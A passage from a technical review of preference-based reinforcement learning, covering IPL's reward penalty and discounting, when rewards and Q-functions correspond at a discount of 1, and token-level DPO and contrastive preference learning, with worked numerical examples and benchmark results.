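Removing the penalty lowered the score on all eight datasets. It fell from 73.6 to 10.4 on hopper-medium-replay and from 59.9 to 4.9 on walker-medium-replay. Hejna and Sadigh think this probably happened because implicit rewards kept growing and made the Q-values explode. The penalty also discourages rewards that jump sharply between similar actions, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from stopping that growth. A version that only subtracted the average implicit reward would help separate the two effects.

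The exact strength of the penalty made little difference in most of their tests. But the penalty acts on Q only through the reward, so it constrains Q less as γ approaches 1. Shifting all Q-values by 10 changes each reward by 0.1 at γ = 0.99 and by 0.01 at γ = 0.999, so the squared change is a hundred times smaller at the higher γ. Developers who raise γ should watch the average Q-value during training and may need a larger λ.

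### IPL against explicit reward models

IPL does about as well as methods with an explicit reward model, but not better overall. It scores higher than the ordinary reward model on only two of the eight datasets. Hejna and Sadigh count it as equal or better on six, because several differences are small. IPL scores clearly lower on hopper-medium-expert (74.5 against 103.0) and walker-medium-replay (59.9 against 68.8). Averaged over the eight datasets, the reward model scores 83.7, and IPL and Preference Transformer both score 79.2.

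IPL's results varied less between runs, with an average standard deviation of 4.8, compared with 8.2 for the reward-model method. IPL is also smaller, with about 279,000 parameters, compared with 348,000 for the reward-model method and 2.9 million for Preference Transformer. It has fewer settings to tune because it has no separate reward network that could be trained for too long or not long enough.

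Tuning seems to matter more than whether the reward is explicit. An earlier implementation of the ordinary reward model scored 11.6 on hopper-medium-replay, while Hejna and Sadigh's version scored 70.2. They attribute the improvement to careful tuning and to training on random pieces of each segment.

The walking tasks are also a doubtful test of whether a method has learned the right reward. They come from D4RL, a collection of recorded behaviour on which offline algorithms can do well even with wrong rewards, partly because the algorithms stay close to that behaviour. This effect is known as the survival instinct, and *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) mostly uses other tasks to avoid it.

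In another experiment, a program labelled 500 to 4,000 pairs on each of five robot-arm tasks. IPL had the higher average success rate in 11 of the 20 combinations of task and dataset size, although many of the gaps were smaller than the variation between runs. In the button-pressing task, IPL succeeded less often than the other method with 500 comparisons (53% versus 66%) but more often with 4,000 (90% versus 78%). These figures are the best points on the averaged learning curves, so they are probably somewhat optimistic for both methods.

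The choice of method mattered more with very small networks of about 14,000 parameters. After 4,000 comparisons, IPL opened a drawer in 96% of attempts, compared with 18% for a reward model of the same total size. But the small reward model was better at pressing a button at every dataset size.

### IPL's two treatments of discounting

IPL's preference model sums the implicit rewards in a segment without discounting, but each reward comes from a discounted Q-function. In Hejna and Sadigh's appendix, the proof that the penalised loss has a single minimum instead describes each comparison with terms of γᵗ and −γᵗ, as if the preference model did discount.

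The difference doesn't affect that proof, because the penalty makes the minimum unique whatever the weights are. But it causes an error in the appendix's extension to rankings, where the formula sums rewards without a discount in the numerator and with one in the denominator. For two segments with a reward of 1 at each of two steps and γ = 0.9, the probabilities of the two orders add up to 1.22 instead of 1. This is probably a notation slip, but an implementation of the ranking version needs the same weights in both places.

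Combining an undiscounted preference model with a discounted Q-function is not a mathematical mistake in itself, and Christiano and colleagues did the same using a separate reward network. In the two-step example, A's predicted chance of being preferred is 71% without a discount in the preference model and 69% with one.

The difference grows with segment length. Hejna and Sadigh trained on segments of 16 steps in the experiment with scripted labels and 64 steps in the walking tasks. At γ = 0.99, a common setting, the last step would count 86% as much as the first in a 16-step segment and 53% as much in a 64-step segment.

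Suppose one 64-step segment has a reward of 1 at its first step and another has a reward of 1.5 at its last. The undiscounted preference model predicts that 62% of people prefer the later, larger reward. But at γ = 0.99 the later reward is worth only 0.80 at the start of the segment, so a policy choosing between them takes the smaller one. The mismatch matters most when segments are long compared with the effective horizon and good and bad events come at different times, and matters little when rewards are spread evenly over the segments.

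The experiment with scripted labels couldn't reveal this problem, because the program picked the segment with the larger undiscounted sum of true rewards. IPL's preference model therefore matched the labels by design. With human raters, the match depends on how they weigh early and late events.

The preference loss therefore can't be used to choose γ, because for every γ below 1, some Q-function corresponds to the same reward. When the preference model is undiscounted, r\* doesn't depend on γ in theory, and changing γ only changes which policy is best for that reward. Accuracy on held-out comparisons could be equally good for γ = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, so a developer who tries both should compare how the policies behave.

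Putting γᵗ into the preference model makes the two parts consistent but assumes that raters discount exponentially. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) does this by writing the reward of a response as a discounted sum of token rewards. More recent work on control often leaves out the discount. *PrefO2O* (2026) uses an undiscounted sum of rewards, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) writes both the partial-return and regret models without a discount.

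### Later methods that learn Q from comparisons

Later methods differ in what they assume people compare and in how they keep the Q-function finite.

| Method | Score in the preference model | Discount in Q |
|---|---|---|
| IPL | Undiscounted sum of implicit rewards | Below 1 |
| O-MAPL | Undiscounted sum of implicit rewards for a team | Below 1 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | Undiscounted average reward | Below 1 |
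| *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* | Outcome of an episode | None, fixed number of steps |

Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2025) extend IPL to teams of agents in *O-MAPL*. They build the team's Q-function as a weighted sum of one Q-function per agent, which keeps the preference loss easy to optimise, and use XQL for the value update. In all 19 of their StarCraft II battle scenarios, O-MAPL won more often than a method that first learned a reward and then a policy. A simpler version that ran IPL separately for each agent often did worse than plain imitation. The preference labels in these experiments came from simple rules or a language model, not from people.

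IPL's penalty pulls rewards towards 0, whereas O-MAPL's pulls them towards 1, because it adds r − r²/2, which is largest at r = 1, to an objective that training maximises. Battles can end early, so pulling rewards upwards could favour long fights over quick wins. Bui and colleagues don't test this, and a developer who uses O-MAPL in tasks with early endings should compare its penalty with one centred on 0.

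Yang and colleagues separate the part of the Q-function that depends on the task from the part that doesn't. Their method first uses recorded behaviour without rewards to learn how often each action leads to each later state, with later visits discounted. For a fixed policy, these discounted counts are the entries of the matrix (I − γP)⁻¹ from the proof. The method then needs the comparisons mainly to select a vector that represents the task, although further training also adjusts the counts to the task.

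With 2,000 scripted comparisons, the method scored an average of 847 on four tasks with a four-legged robot, compared with 631 for the best competitor. On another four such tests, cutting the comparisons to 200 lowered its performance by only about 10%. But it almost completely failed to reach one of four goals in a navigation task, scoring 6 to the best competitor's 78, because the recorded behaviour included few visits to that area. The discount is built into the counts, so changing γ later requires repeating the first stage of training.

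*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyses comparisons of two actions in the same state and applies the Bradley–Terry model to their Q-values. This avoids IPL's mismatch because it uses no separate sum over a segment. The method assumes that the rater's judgement already includes future rewards, with the same discount as the Q-function. This is a strong assumption, because people would have to predict what follows each action and discount it correctly.

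Some methods stay closer to ordinary reinforcement learning. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps a reward model and adds a Bellman loss, which penalises disagreement between the rewards and the value function. *Binary Reward Labeling* (2024) shows that a form of Q-learning that trains directly on comparisons is equivalent to turning the comparisons into binary reward labels and running Q-learning on those.

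Fixing the number of steps in each episode also keeps Q finite, without a discount below 1. *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback* (2026) learns Q-functions in this setting, with episodes of H steps. Longer episodes still make learning harder, because the difference in return between two episodes can be as large as H. The Bradley–Terry curve is almost flat at large differences, so the answers contain little information about the exact size of the difference. The paper measures this effect by the inverse of the curve's smallest slope, which rises from about 150 for H = 5 to about 22,000 for H = 10.

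## Setting the discount to 1: when rewards and Q-functions still correspond

With a discount factor of 1, a reward function still has exactly one Q-function if every episode must end within a fixed number of steps, as a language model's response does with a length limit. In a task that never ends, most reward functions have no finite Q-function, and the others have infinitely many.

### A loop that never ends

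The proof for γ below 1 inverts the matrix I − γP, where P holds the probabilities that one state-action pair follows another. At γ = 1 this becomes I − P, which has no inverse in an endless task because each row of P sums to 1. Adding any constant to every Q-value also adds it to the value of every next state. The two changes cancel in the formula for the implicit reward, so infinitely many Q-functions give the same reward.

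Going from rewards to Q-values fails too. Suppose an agent alternates forever between two states, X and Y, with no choice of action. It gets a reward of 1 in X and 0 in Y, so

Q(X) = 1 + γ Q(Y) and Q(Y) = γ Q(X)

which gives Q(X) = 1/(1−γ²).

| γ | Q(X) | Q(Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 500.3 | 499.7 |
| 1 | No solution | No solution |

At γ = 1, the equations require Q(X) to be 1 higher than Q(Y) and also equal to it, so they have no solution. A solution exists only if the two rewards sum to zero. With rewards of 1 and −1, any pair of values works as long as Q(X) is 1 higher, such as 5 and 4 or 105 and 104. None of these values is a return in the usual sense, because the running total from X alternates between 1 and 0 forever. In larger endless tasks, the equivalent condition is that the policy's long-run average reward is zero, which a learned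 reward will almost never meet exactly.

Comparisons between equal-length segments don't reveal the problem, because rewards of 0.5 and −0.5 predict the same choices as rewards of 1 and 0 but do have Q-values at γ = 1. A method such as IPL could therefore fit the comparisons well while all its Q-values drift up or down together. Hejna and Sadigh's penalty on implicit rewards can't stop this drift at γ = 1, because shifting all the Q-values by the same amount no longer changes the rewards.

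### Bootstrapping without a contraction

When the discount is below 1, the Bellman update is a contraction, so repeating it shrinks any error to 1% of its original size within 44 passes at γ = 0.9, 459 at 0.99 and 4,603 at 0.999. At γ = 1, the error is not guaranteed to shrink. In the loop with rewards of 1 and −1, a guess that is 10 too high in both states stays 10 too high after every pass. With rewards of 1 and 0, values that start at 0 grow by 1 every two passes without limit.

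Many deep reinforcement learning algorithms bootstrap in the same way from sampled data. At γ = 1, an overestimate of the next state's value passes back in full to the current state, and in a loop it returns to the state where it started. Algorithms that take the maximum over actions make this worse, because the maximum tends to pick actions with overestimated values.

A learning rate that is too high can also make Q-values climb steadily. To tell whether this or the missing discount is the cause in an endless task, a developer can subtract the average reward from every reward and train again. If the Q-values stop climbing, the missing discount is the likely cause.

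### Tasks that are certain to end

The correspondence returns if the policy is certain to reach a terminal state eventually. A terminal state has a value of 0, so the matrix only needs to cover the state-action pairs before it. In this smaller matrix, P_N, some rows sum to less than 1 because part of the probability goes to ending. Its powers shrink to zero, and the sum

Q = (I − P_N)⁻¹ r = r + P_N r + P_N² r + …

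is finite without a discount.

If the loop has a 10% chance of ending after every step, its Q-values at γ = 1 are 5.26 and 4.74, the same as those of the endless loop at γ = 0.9. A chance of ending after only one of the two states is enough to keep the Q-values finite. If the loop can end only after Y, again with a 10% chance, Q(X) is 10 and Q(Y) is 9. Errors then shrink less regularly. An error of 10 in both states becomes 10 in X and 9 in Y after one pass, and 9 in both after two.

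Finding the best policy is harder, because the algorithm may consider policies that never end. In the door example, leaving earns 1 and waiting earns 0. At γ = 1, the value of waiting has to satisfy

Q(wait) = max(1, Q(wait))

which is true of every number from 1 upwards. An algorithm that starts with Q(wait) = 50 has already solved the equation, and its agent waits forever. At γ = 0.99, the only solution is 0.99, so the agent leaves.

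A penalty for moving away from the reference policy can also restore a unique solution. If the reference policy ends the episode with probability p at each step, an agent that never ends it incurs a penalty of −β log(1−p) per step. The soft Bellman equation has a finite solution as long as the reward per step for continuing is less than this penalty. For text, the penalty may be too small to ensure this. If the reference model ends its response with a probability of 1 in 200 at each token and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.0005 per token. A reward model that scored every token 0.001 too high would then give endless text infinite value unless there was a length limit.

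### The proof for text

Text generation with a length limit meets a stronger condition. Each token makes the text longer, so no state can occur twice, and every response ends after at most T tokens. The powers of the matrix become exactly zero after T steps, so the sum has finitely many terms. *ShiQ* gives the finite horizon as the reason γ can safely be 1.

Rafailov and colleagues show in Lemma 1 that reward functions and optimal Q-functions in the token-level decision process correspond one to one "under mild assumptions". The lemma replaces the results on IQ-Learn and IPL, which need a discount below 1. Its proof, in their appendix, has two parts.

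1. Suppose two different reward functions had the same optimal Q-function. Start at the ends of all possible responses and work back to the first place where the rewards differ. All later rewards are the same, so the value of the next state is the same too. Since Q is the reward plus this value, the Q-functions must differ at that place, which is a contradiction.
2. Every Q-function belongs to some reward function, because r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) gives a reward for every token.

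A two-token limit is enough to show both directions. In the table, β is 1, the reference policy picks each of two options with probability 1/2, and only the response "A" followed by the end token has a reward.

| Text after the prompt | Next token | Reward | Value of the next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | End | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | B (reaches the limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| None | A | 0 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
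| None | End | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top two rows give the state after "A" a value of 0.62, which is used in the third row. Subtracting the fourth column from the fifth recovers the rewards.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that any language model is the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, although that reward may not be smooth or well behaved. They also use the lemma to derive the DPO loss token by token. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) applies IQ-Learn's approach to the same kind of task, with a fixed horizon instead of a discount. It shows that ordinary training on example answers maximises a version of IQ-Learn's objective.

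The appendix states the lemma "for a fixed policy", but the proof uses optimal values and doesn't need a fixed policy. Rafailov and colleagues also say that the proof doesn't work in general decision processes, only in those where it is impossible to return to an earlier state. They are right about the proof, but the correspondence can still hold when states recur, as it does in the loop with a 10% chance of ending.

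Never returning to a state isn't sufficient either. If text had neither an end token nor a length limit, no state would recur, but if every reward were 0, a Q-value of 5 at every token would satisfy the Bellman equation just as well as a Q-value of 0. The proof would have no last token to start from, so it relies heavily on the length limit.

The backward argument also covers other tasks with a fixed number of steps. Rafailov and colleagues extend it to diffusion models, which turn noise into an image in a set number of steps. It also applies to a robot task of fixed length if the state includes the remaining time, because the robot can return to a position but not to an earlier time.

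### Testing the assumptions

The lemma makes three mild assumptions: there is an end token, the value after it is 0, and length is limited. A free constant in the model's outputs also poses a problem when the lemma is applied to a real model.

A response must earn no reward after the end token. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes generation as an undiscounted task of indefinite length, in which the end token leads to an absorbing state with no reward. *Trust Region Policy Distillation* (2026) also adds an absorbing state and writes the Q-function as an infinite undiscounted sum.

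Without a length limit, such a sum is safe only if the model is certain to stop, and a positive chance of stopping at every token doesn't guarantee that. If the chance were 1/4 at the first token, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, half of all responses would never end. A chance of at least 0.1% at every token is enough, and it keeps the average length to at most 1,000 tokens. Sampling methods that discard unlikely tokens can break this condition by setting the end token's chance to 0.

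At γ = 1, the code has to set the value after the end token to 0, because the Bellman equation doesn't determine it. For an absorbing state with no reward, the equation is V = V, which any number satisfies. If a network predicts 5 there instead, every Q-value in the response is 5 too high. At γ = 0.99, the error would shrink to 0.03 over 500 tokens. Checking whether the training target for the last token equals its reward is a simple way to detect this error.

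The text must also show how close the limit is. A limit on the number of tokens meets this condition, because the state contains the whole text. A limit on running time or cost doesn't, because the same text can be reached with different amounts of time or money left. The condition also fails if the model sees only the most recent part of a long text, because a model that repeats itself can then return to the same visible state. Agents that clear or summarise their context can have the same problem.

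Tools make the next state uncertain, but rewards and Q-functions still correspond if every run has a length limit. *ShiQ* notes that its results generally hold for random transitions too. With random transitions, the formula subtracts the average value of the possible next states, and a single recorded tool output gives only a noisy estimate of that average.

### The free constant in the logits

A language model outputs a raw number, called a logit, for each possible next token, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits serve as Q-values, adding the same amount to all of them in one state changes the implied rewards but not the policy, as with IQ-Learn.

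In the two-token example, adding 5 to both Q-values after "A" changes the rewards of the two possible last tokens from 1 and 0 to 6 and 5, and the reward for writing "A" from 0 to −5. The total rewards for the two responses are still 1 and 0. Rafailov and colleagues show that such shifts never change the predicted preferences if the responses share a prompt and the value at the end is 0. Lemma 1 therefore links rewards to Q-functions but not to policies.

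According to *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025), the optimal policy's logits and Q-values match in each state once the policy's average logit is subtracted from the logits and its average Q-value from the Q-values. The difference measures how much better a token is than the policy's average choice, so developers should use it instead of raw logits to compare tokens from different states.

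The free constant also causes trouble at the start of training. If all rewards are 0, the reference policy is already optimal and nothing should change, but *ShiQ* shows that a Bellman loss on the raw logits still produces an update. Let v(s) be the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the logits in state s. If v is 12 at one token and 15 at the next, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1, the equation is off by 0.1 × (15 − 12) = 0.3, as if the token had earned an unexpected reward. *ShiQ* removes this error by subtracting the reference model's logits and values:

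β(ℓ(s,a) − ℓ_ref(s,a)) = r(s,a) + γβ(v(s′) − v_ref(s′))

Here ℓ stands for the logits. Both sides are 0 when the reward is 0 and the model equals the reference. This makes a good test of any Q-learning code that starts from a reference model, because the first update should leave the model unchanged when all rewards are 0.

A unique Q-function can still be slow to learn. When only the last token has a reward, one-step bootstrapping moves the reward information back one token per update, so it takes 500 updates to reach the start of a 500-token response. *ShiQ* avoids this delay by summing the rewards and penalties from each token to the end of the response. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way on helpfulness and harmlessness data, using undiscounted scores for whole responses, reached about the same reward as the best of three other methods. This result supports Q-learning at γ =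 1, but it doesn't test a preference-based version because the model learned from scored responses rather than comparisons.

### Substitutes for tasks that may not end

Developers can avoid the problem by using a discount just below 1, cutting the task into frames of fixed length, or maximising the average reward per step. For the endless loop with rewards of 1 and 0, these methods give quite different Q-values.

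| Substitute | Q(X) | Q(Y) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.999 | 500.3 | 499.7 | 0.5 |
| Frames of 100 steps, γ = 1 | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Frames of 101 steps, γ = 1 | 51 | 50 | 1 |
| Average reward | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Like Knox and colleagues, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used γ = 0.999 to compute and evaluate policies in the undiscounted delivery game, so that a van that never finishes still has a finite return (−1,000 if every move earns −1). They describe the effect on good policies as negligible, which is true for short routes. If the van makes 14 moves at −1 each and then earns 50 on arrival, its return is 36 at γ = 1 and 35.4 at γ = 0.999.

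With the same discount, the first token of a 1,000-token text response would receive only 37% of the final score. A finite return can also hide that a policy never finishes. Repeating the evaluation at γ = 0.9999 reveals this, because the successful van's return barely changes, to 35.9, while the wandering van's falls to −10,000.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang, Wei and Ying, 2024) presents an algorithm that has no reward model. It starts at the last step of an episode, where a rater compares batches of runs that begin with different actions until the algorithm has found the best action in every state. The algorithm then moves back one step and repeats the process, following the actions already chosen for the later steps. For endless tasks, which have no last step, it uses a discount below 1 and cuts the task into frames of H steps, treating each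 frame as an episode. At every step, the final agent uses the policy learned for the first step of a frame.

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring everything after the frame changes the optimal Q-values by at most γᴴ/(1−γ). The resulting policy loses at most 2γᴴ/(1−γ)² in return. The table shows how long a frame has to be for this bound to guarantee a loss of at most 0.1.

| γ | Frame length | Highest possible return |
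|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 73 steps | 10 |
| 0.99 | 1,215 steps | 100 |
| 0.999 | 16,803 steps | 1,000 |
| 1 | No length is enough | Unlimited |

Zhang and colleagues also describe raters who choose the batch with the higher undiscounted total, but their proof discounts the rewards within a frame. In the earlier choice between 1 now and 2 after a hundred steps, these raters prefer the 2, while the best policy at γ = 0.99 takes the 1. The guarantee therefore requires raters who discount as the task does. The paper's experiments used a task with only two steps, so they don't test the frames.

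Frames at γ = 1 have no such bound, because they leave out later rewards that should count in full. The result can be arbitrary. In the loop, the two states look equally good with 100 steps, but X looks better by a full point with 101.

The average-reward method subtracts the policy's long-run average reward, g, at every step:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) − g + E[V(s′)]

In the loop, g is 0.5. The adjusted rewards average zero, which is the condition for a solution at γ = 1. The Q-values are still determined only up to a constant, which the table chooses by convention so that they average 0. This method suits comparisons of equal-length segments, which can't determine a constant in the reward anyway. But it assumes the average reward is the same from every starting state, so a single g doesn't work if an agent can get stuck in either of two loops with different averages.

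The average also ignores anything that happens only a limited number of times. A policy that earns an extra 100 at the start and 0.5 per step afterwards has the same average as one that earns 0.5 per step throughout. This makes the method a poor fit for text. If nothing follows a response, its average reward over infinite time is 0, however good it is. If the next prompt follows immediately, the average favours short answers. A 100-token response with a score of 1 earns 0.01 per token, while a better 200-token response with a score of 1.2 earns only 0.006.

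## Training a policy directly from comparisons

DPO can train a policy without a value function because the values cancel in the sum of a response's implicit rewards. At γ = 1, they cancel automatically. At a lower discount factor, they cancel only if raters discount at the same rate as the policy's objective and the loss gives later tokens less weight.

### DPO for whole responses

DPO began as a method for the contextual bandit. If r(x,y) is the reward for a response y to a prompt x, the policy should maximise this reward minus β times the KL penalty. The best policy is:

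π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. There are far too many possible responses to compute this sum. But solving for the reward puts it in a separate term:

r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

Both responses have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) drops out of the difference that the Bradley–Terry model uses. What remains is the implicit reward h(y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the loss for a pair is

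−log P(chosen preferred to rejected) = log(1 + exp(h(rejected) − h(chosen)))

Suppose β = 0.1, and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 2. The implicit rewards are then 0.3 and −0.2, so the model gives the chosen response a 62% chance of being preferred, and the loss is 0.47.

### DPO for single tokens

Rafailov and colleagues derive the same loss in the token-level decision process. For the best policy, β log(π/π_ref) equals Q − V, and Q is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. If ℓₜ stands for β log(π/π_ref) at token t, then:

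ℓₜ = rₜ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

At γ = 1, the sum over a response adds the value of each intermediate state once and subtracts it once. For a response of T tokens, this leaves

ℓ₀ + … + ℓ_(T−1) = r₀ + … + r_(T−1) + V(s_T) − V(s₀)

V(s_T) is 0 because the response has ended. V(s₀), the value of the prompt, equals β log Z(x) from the first derivation. It is the same for both responses, so it cancels when one sum is subtracted from the other. The difference between the sums is therefore the difference in total reward, and the loss is again the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that the ℓ values can represent any token-level reward, up to changes that affect neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

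The values cancel only if both responses start from the same prompt, both reach a terminal state, and the preference model uses the same discount as the policy's objective.

If the prompts differ, their values don't cancel in the comparison. Suppose two responses earn the same total reward, but one prompt has a value of 2 and the other 0.5. The sums of ℓ then differ by 1.5, and the loss implies that 82% of raters prefer the response to the prompt with the lower value. If a response is cut off before it ends, V(s_T) also remains, so two unfinished answers with equal rewards get different scores when one is expected to earn more reward from that point.

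### When the discounts differ

Suppose raters add up rewards without a discount, but the developer wants the best policy for a discount factor γ below 1. The reward at each token is then rₜ = ℓₜ + V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁). In the raters' sum, each intermediate value V(s) appears once in full and once multiplied by −γ, which leaves (1 − γ)V(s). The table shows all four combinations, and its sums over V cover the states between the prompt and the end.

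| Raters | Policy's objective | The raters' total equals |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscounted | Undiscounted | Σ ℓₜ + V(s₀) |
| Undiscounted | Discounted | Σ ℓₜ + V(s₀) + (1−γ) Σ V(sₜ) |
| Discounted | Discounted | Σ γᵗ ℓₜ + V(s₀) |
| Discounted | Undiscounted | Σ γᵗ ℓₜ + V(s₀) − (1−γ) Σ γᵗ⁻¹ V(sₜ) |

The leftover terms depend on the states a response passes through, so they differ between the two responses and don't cancel. If the two discounts are equal and below 1, there are no leftover terms, but the loss has to multiply each ℓₜ by γᵗ.

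For example, take two three-token responses at γ = 0.9, each with a reward of 2 on its last token. Response A opens well and could have ended better than it did, while for Response B no better ending was available at any point. The table gives the ℓ values of the best policy.

| Token | Reward (both) | Value before it, A | ℓ, A | Value before it, B | ℓ, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.1 |
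| Second | 0 | 2 | 0.7 | 1 | −0.1 |
| Third | 2 | 3 | −1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Plain sum | 2 | | 0.5 | | 0.8 |
| Sum with weights 1, 0.9 and 0.81 | 1.62 | | 0.62 | | 0.62 |

Raters see equal totals and split evenly. The plain sums differ by 0.3 because the leftover term is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for A and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 for B. Under the DPO loss, the predicted share of raters who prefer A is therefore only 43%, and training would change a policy that is already optimal for its objective. The weighted sums are equal, which matches the even split, but they match raters who don't discount only because both rewards come at the third token.

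The effect on length is easier to see when the first token determines the rest of the response. Suppose a 100-token and a 200-token response both score 1 at the end. For the optimal policy at γ = 0.99, the ℓ sums are 0.37 and 0.14, each minus the value of the prompt, so DPO's preference model gives the shorter response a 56% chance of being preferred. If raters actually choose each response equally often, training removes this bias towards the shorter one and moves the policy to the optimum for γ = 1. When raters don't discount, ordinary DPO always trains for γ = 1, even if a paper's preliminaries define a discount below 1.

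IPL can combine undiscounted preferences with a discounted objective because its loss contains the value function V. DPO eliminates V from its loss, so it can't represent the value term that remains when the two discount factors differ. A developer who wants this combination needs a value function or a separate reward model.

### Contrastive preference learning

When segments end before the episode does, the sum of ℓ over a segment is its partial return plus the change in value from its start to its end. If transitions are deterministic, this sum is the negated regret. The change in value, which causes errors in DPO under the partial-return model, is therefore correct to include if raters judge segments by regret, as CPL assumes they do.

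Hejna and colleagues use an objective that rewards randomness in the policy instead of penalising distance from a reference. The optimal advantage is then A\*(s,a) = α log π(a|s), where α sets the strength of the randomness term. Substituting this into the regret model gives each segment the score

Σ γᵗ α log π(aₜ|sₜ)

Training compares the scores of two segments with the Bradley–Terry model, as in DPO. Each advantage already subtracts the value of its own state, so state values don't have to cancel between the segments, which can start in different states and end anywhere. If the objective includes a reference policy, log π becomes log(π/π_ref), and DPO is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.

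In the regret model, the discount determines how far ahead the rater looks and how much weight events inside the segment get. Only the weighting appears in the loss, because the rater's lookahead is already part of A\*. If a rater looks ahead with γ = 0.99 but counts all mistakes in a clip equally, using weights of 1 in the loss leads to the best policy for γ = 0.99. Hejna and colleagues use a single γ for both roles. They list as a limitation that CPL assumes the rater's discount is known, since raters would find this difficult to communicate.

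CPL also removes the undetermined constant in the reward, because adding the same nonzero amount to all of a policy's log-probabilities would stop the probabilities from summing to 1.

With limited data, many policies still fit the comparisons equally well. In an example from the paper, a state has three actions, and raters have compared only the first two, with an even split. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these answers as well as 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, even though the second set favours the action nobody judged. Hejna and colleagues break the tie by multiplying the rejected segment's score by λ, a number below 1 and usually 0.5. This favours policies that stay close to the recorded actions.

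### How CPL performed

The main experiments used six simulated robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld, a standard benchmark. Hejna and colleagues recorded 2,500 episodes per task from policies with success rates between 16% and 60%, then cut the episodes into 64-step segments. To label pairs of segments, they trained another agent until it always succeeded and used its value estimates to calculate regret. One dataset had 2,500 segments with every pair compared, and the other had 20,000 segments in 10,000 pairs.

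With the robot's coordinates as input, CPL beat the other offline methods on five of the six tasks in the 10,000-pair dataset, and it did even better when every pair was compared. With camera images as input, CPL and P-IQL were about equal on the 10,000 pairs, but when every pair was compared, CPL beat P-IQL on four tasks and tied on one. Training from images took 10.2 hours for CPL and 16.5 hours for P-IQL, and CPL had 2.1 million parameters, compared with 9.6 million for P-IQL. PPO did not consistently do better than CPL, even though it collected 3.84 million extra steps of experience.

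The labels followed the regret model exactly, which suits CPL. They should also have helped P-IQL, which in effect received an estimate of the optimal advantage as its reward. The labels were hard to produce because several ways of estimating the advantage that are equivalent in theory disagreed in practice. Hejna and colleagues picked the one that agreed best with the others. The results support learning a policy from regret-based labels, but they don't test discounted weights because CPL ran at γ = 1.

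Results with human preferences were mixed. The table shows normalised scores on D4RL walking tasks, with 100 comparisons for each medium-expert dataset and 500 for each medium-replay dataset.

| Data | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, medium-expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, medium-replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
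| Hopper, medium-replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on hopper-medium-expert and far behind on walker-medium-replay. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the walker preferences don't follow the regret model, because a single person gave them according to rules fixed in advance. This is plausible, but they didn't collect new labels to test it. They also changed the method for these tasks because there were so few comparisons. They first trained a model to predict which of two whole segments the person would prefer, then used its predictions to label many more pairs for CPL. Errors in that model could also explain the low walker score.

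### What a DPO model learns about single tokens

DPO trains on one preference per pair of responses, but the trained model has an ℓ value for every token. Comparisons of all possible responses to a prompt would fully determine these values, because the probability of any opening is the sum of the probabilities of the responses that start with it. With real data, the model has to generalise from other responses that contain similar phrases.

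Rafailov and colleagues looked for signs of this in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they trained on the Reddit summaries from Stiennon and colleagues. In one post, a job applicant asks whether to negotiate an offer of $38,000 for an entry-level position. The researchers altered a correct summary to mention an offer of 250k and a management position. The ℓ values stood out at both errors and changed little elsewhere. The model also identified a "busted knee" and an "iPhone" that didn't belong in two other summaries.

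A low ℓ value means that preference training made the word less likely in that place. Surprise alone doesn't produce a low value, because the reference policy also gives a surprising word a low probability. But the evidence for this method consists of a few examples shown as coloured text, with no count of how often it finds an error or flags a correct word. Rafailov and colleagues call the evidence qualitative and ask for larger studies.

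The second experiment used beam search, which keeps several partial responses and continues the most probable ones. In theory, searching for the most probable text under the best policy is equivalent to searching for high reward with a perfect value function. The equivalence requires γ = 1, because with a lower γ the search would have to weight the log-probabilities by γᵗ.

On 256 test posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, keeping five candidates in beam search improved the win rate against the preferred human summaries by 10–15% over keeping one. With more than five, the win rate fell and the summaries became extremely long, which Rafailov and colleagues interpret as over-optimisation of an imperfect learned reward. The experiment fits their theory, but a comparison with beam search on the reference model would show how much of the gain comes from preference training.

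They also explain why chosen responses often become less likely during DPO training. The average of ℓ over responses from the reference policy is −β KL(π_ref‖π), which is 0 at the start and negative once the policies differ. Developers often fine-tune the reference on the chosen responses first, which makes those responses typical of it, so their average ℓ has to fall. In the experiments, after such fine-tuning, the implicit rewards of chosen and rejected summaries both fell while the gap between them grew. Without the fine-tuning, DPO showed no clear trend. A drop in the probability of chosen responses is therefore not evidence that the discount is wrong.

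### Weighting tokens by position

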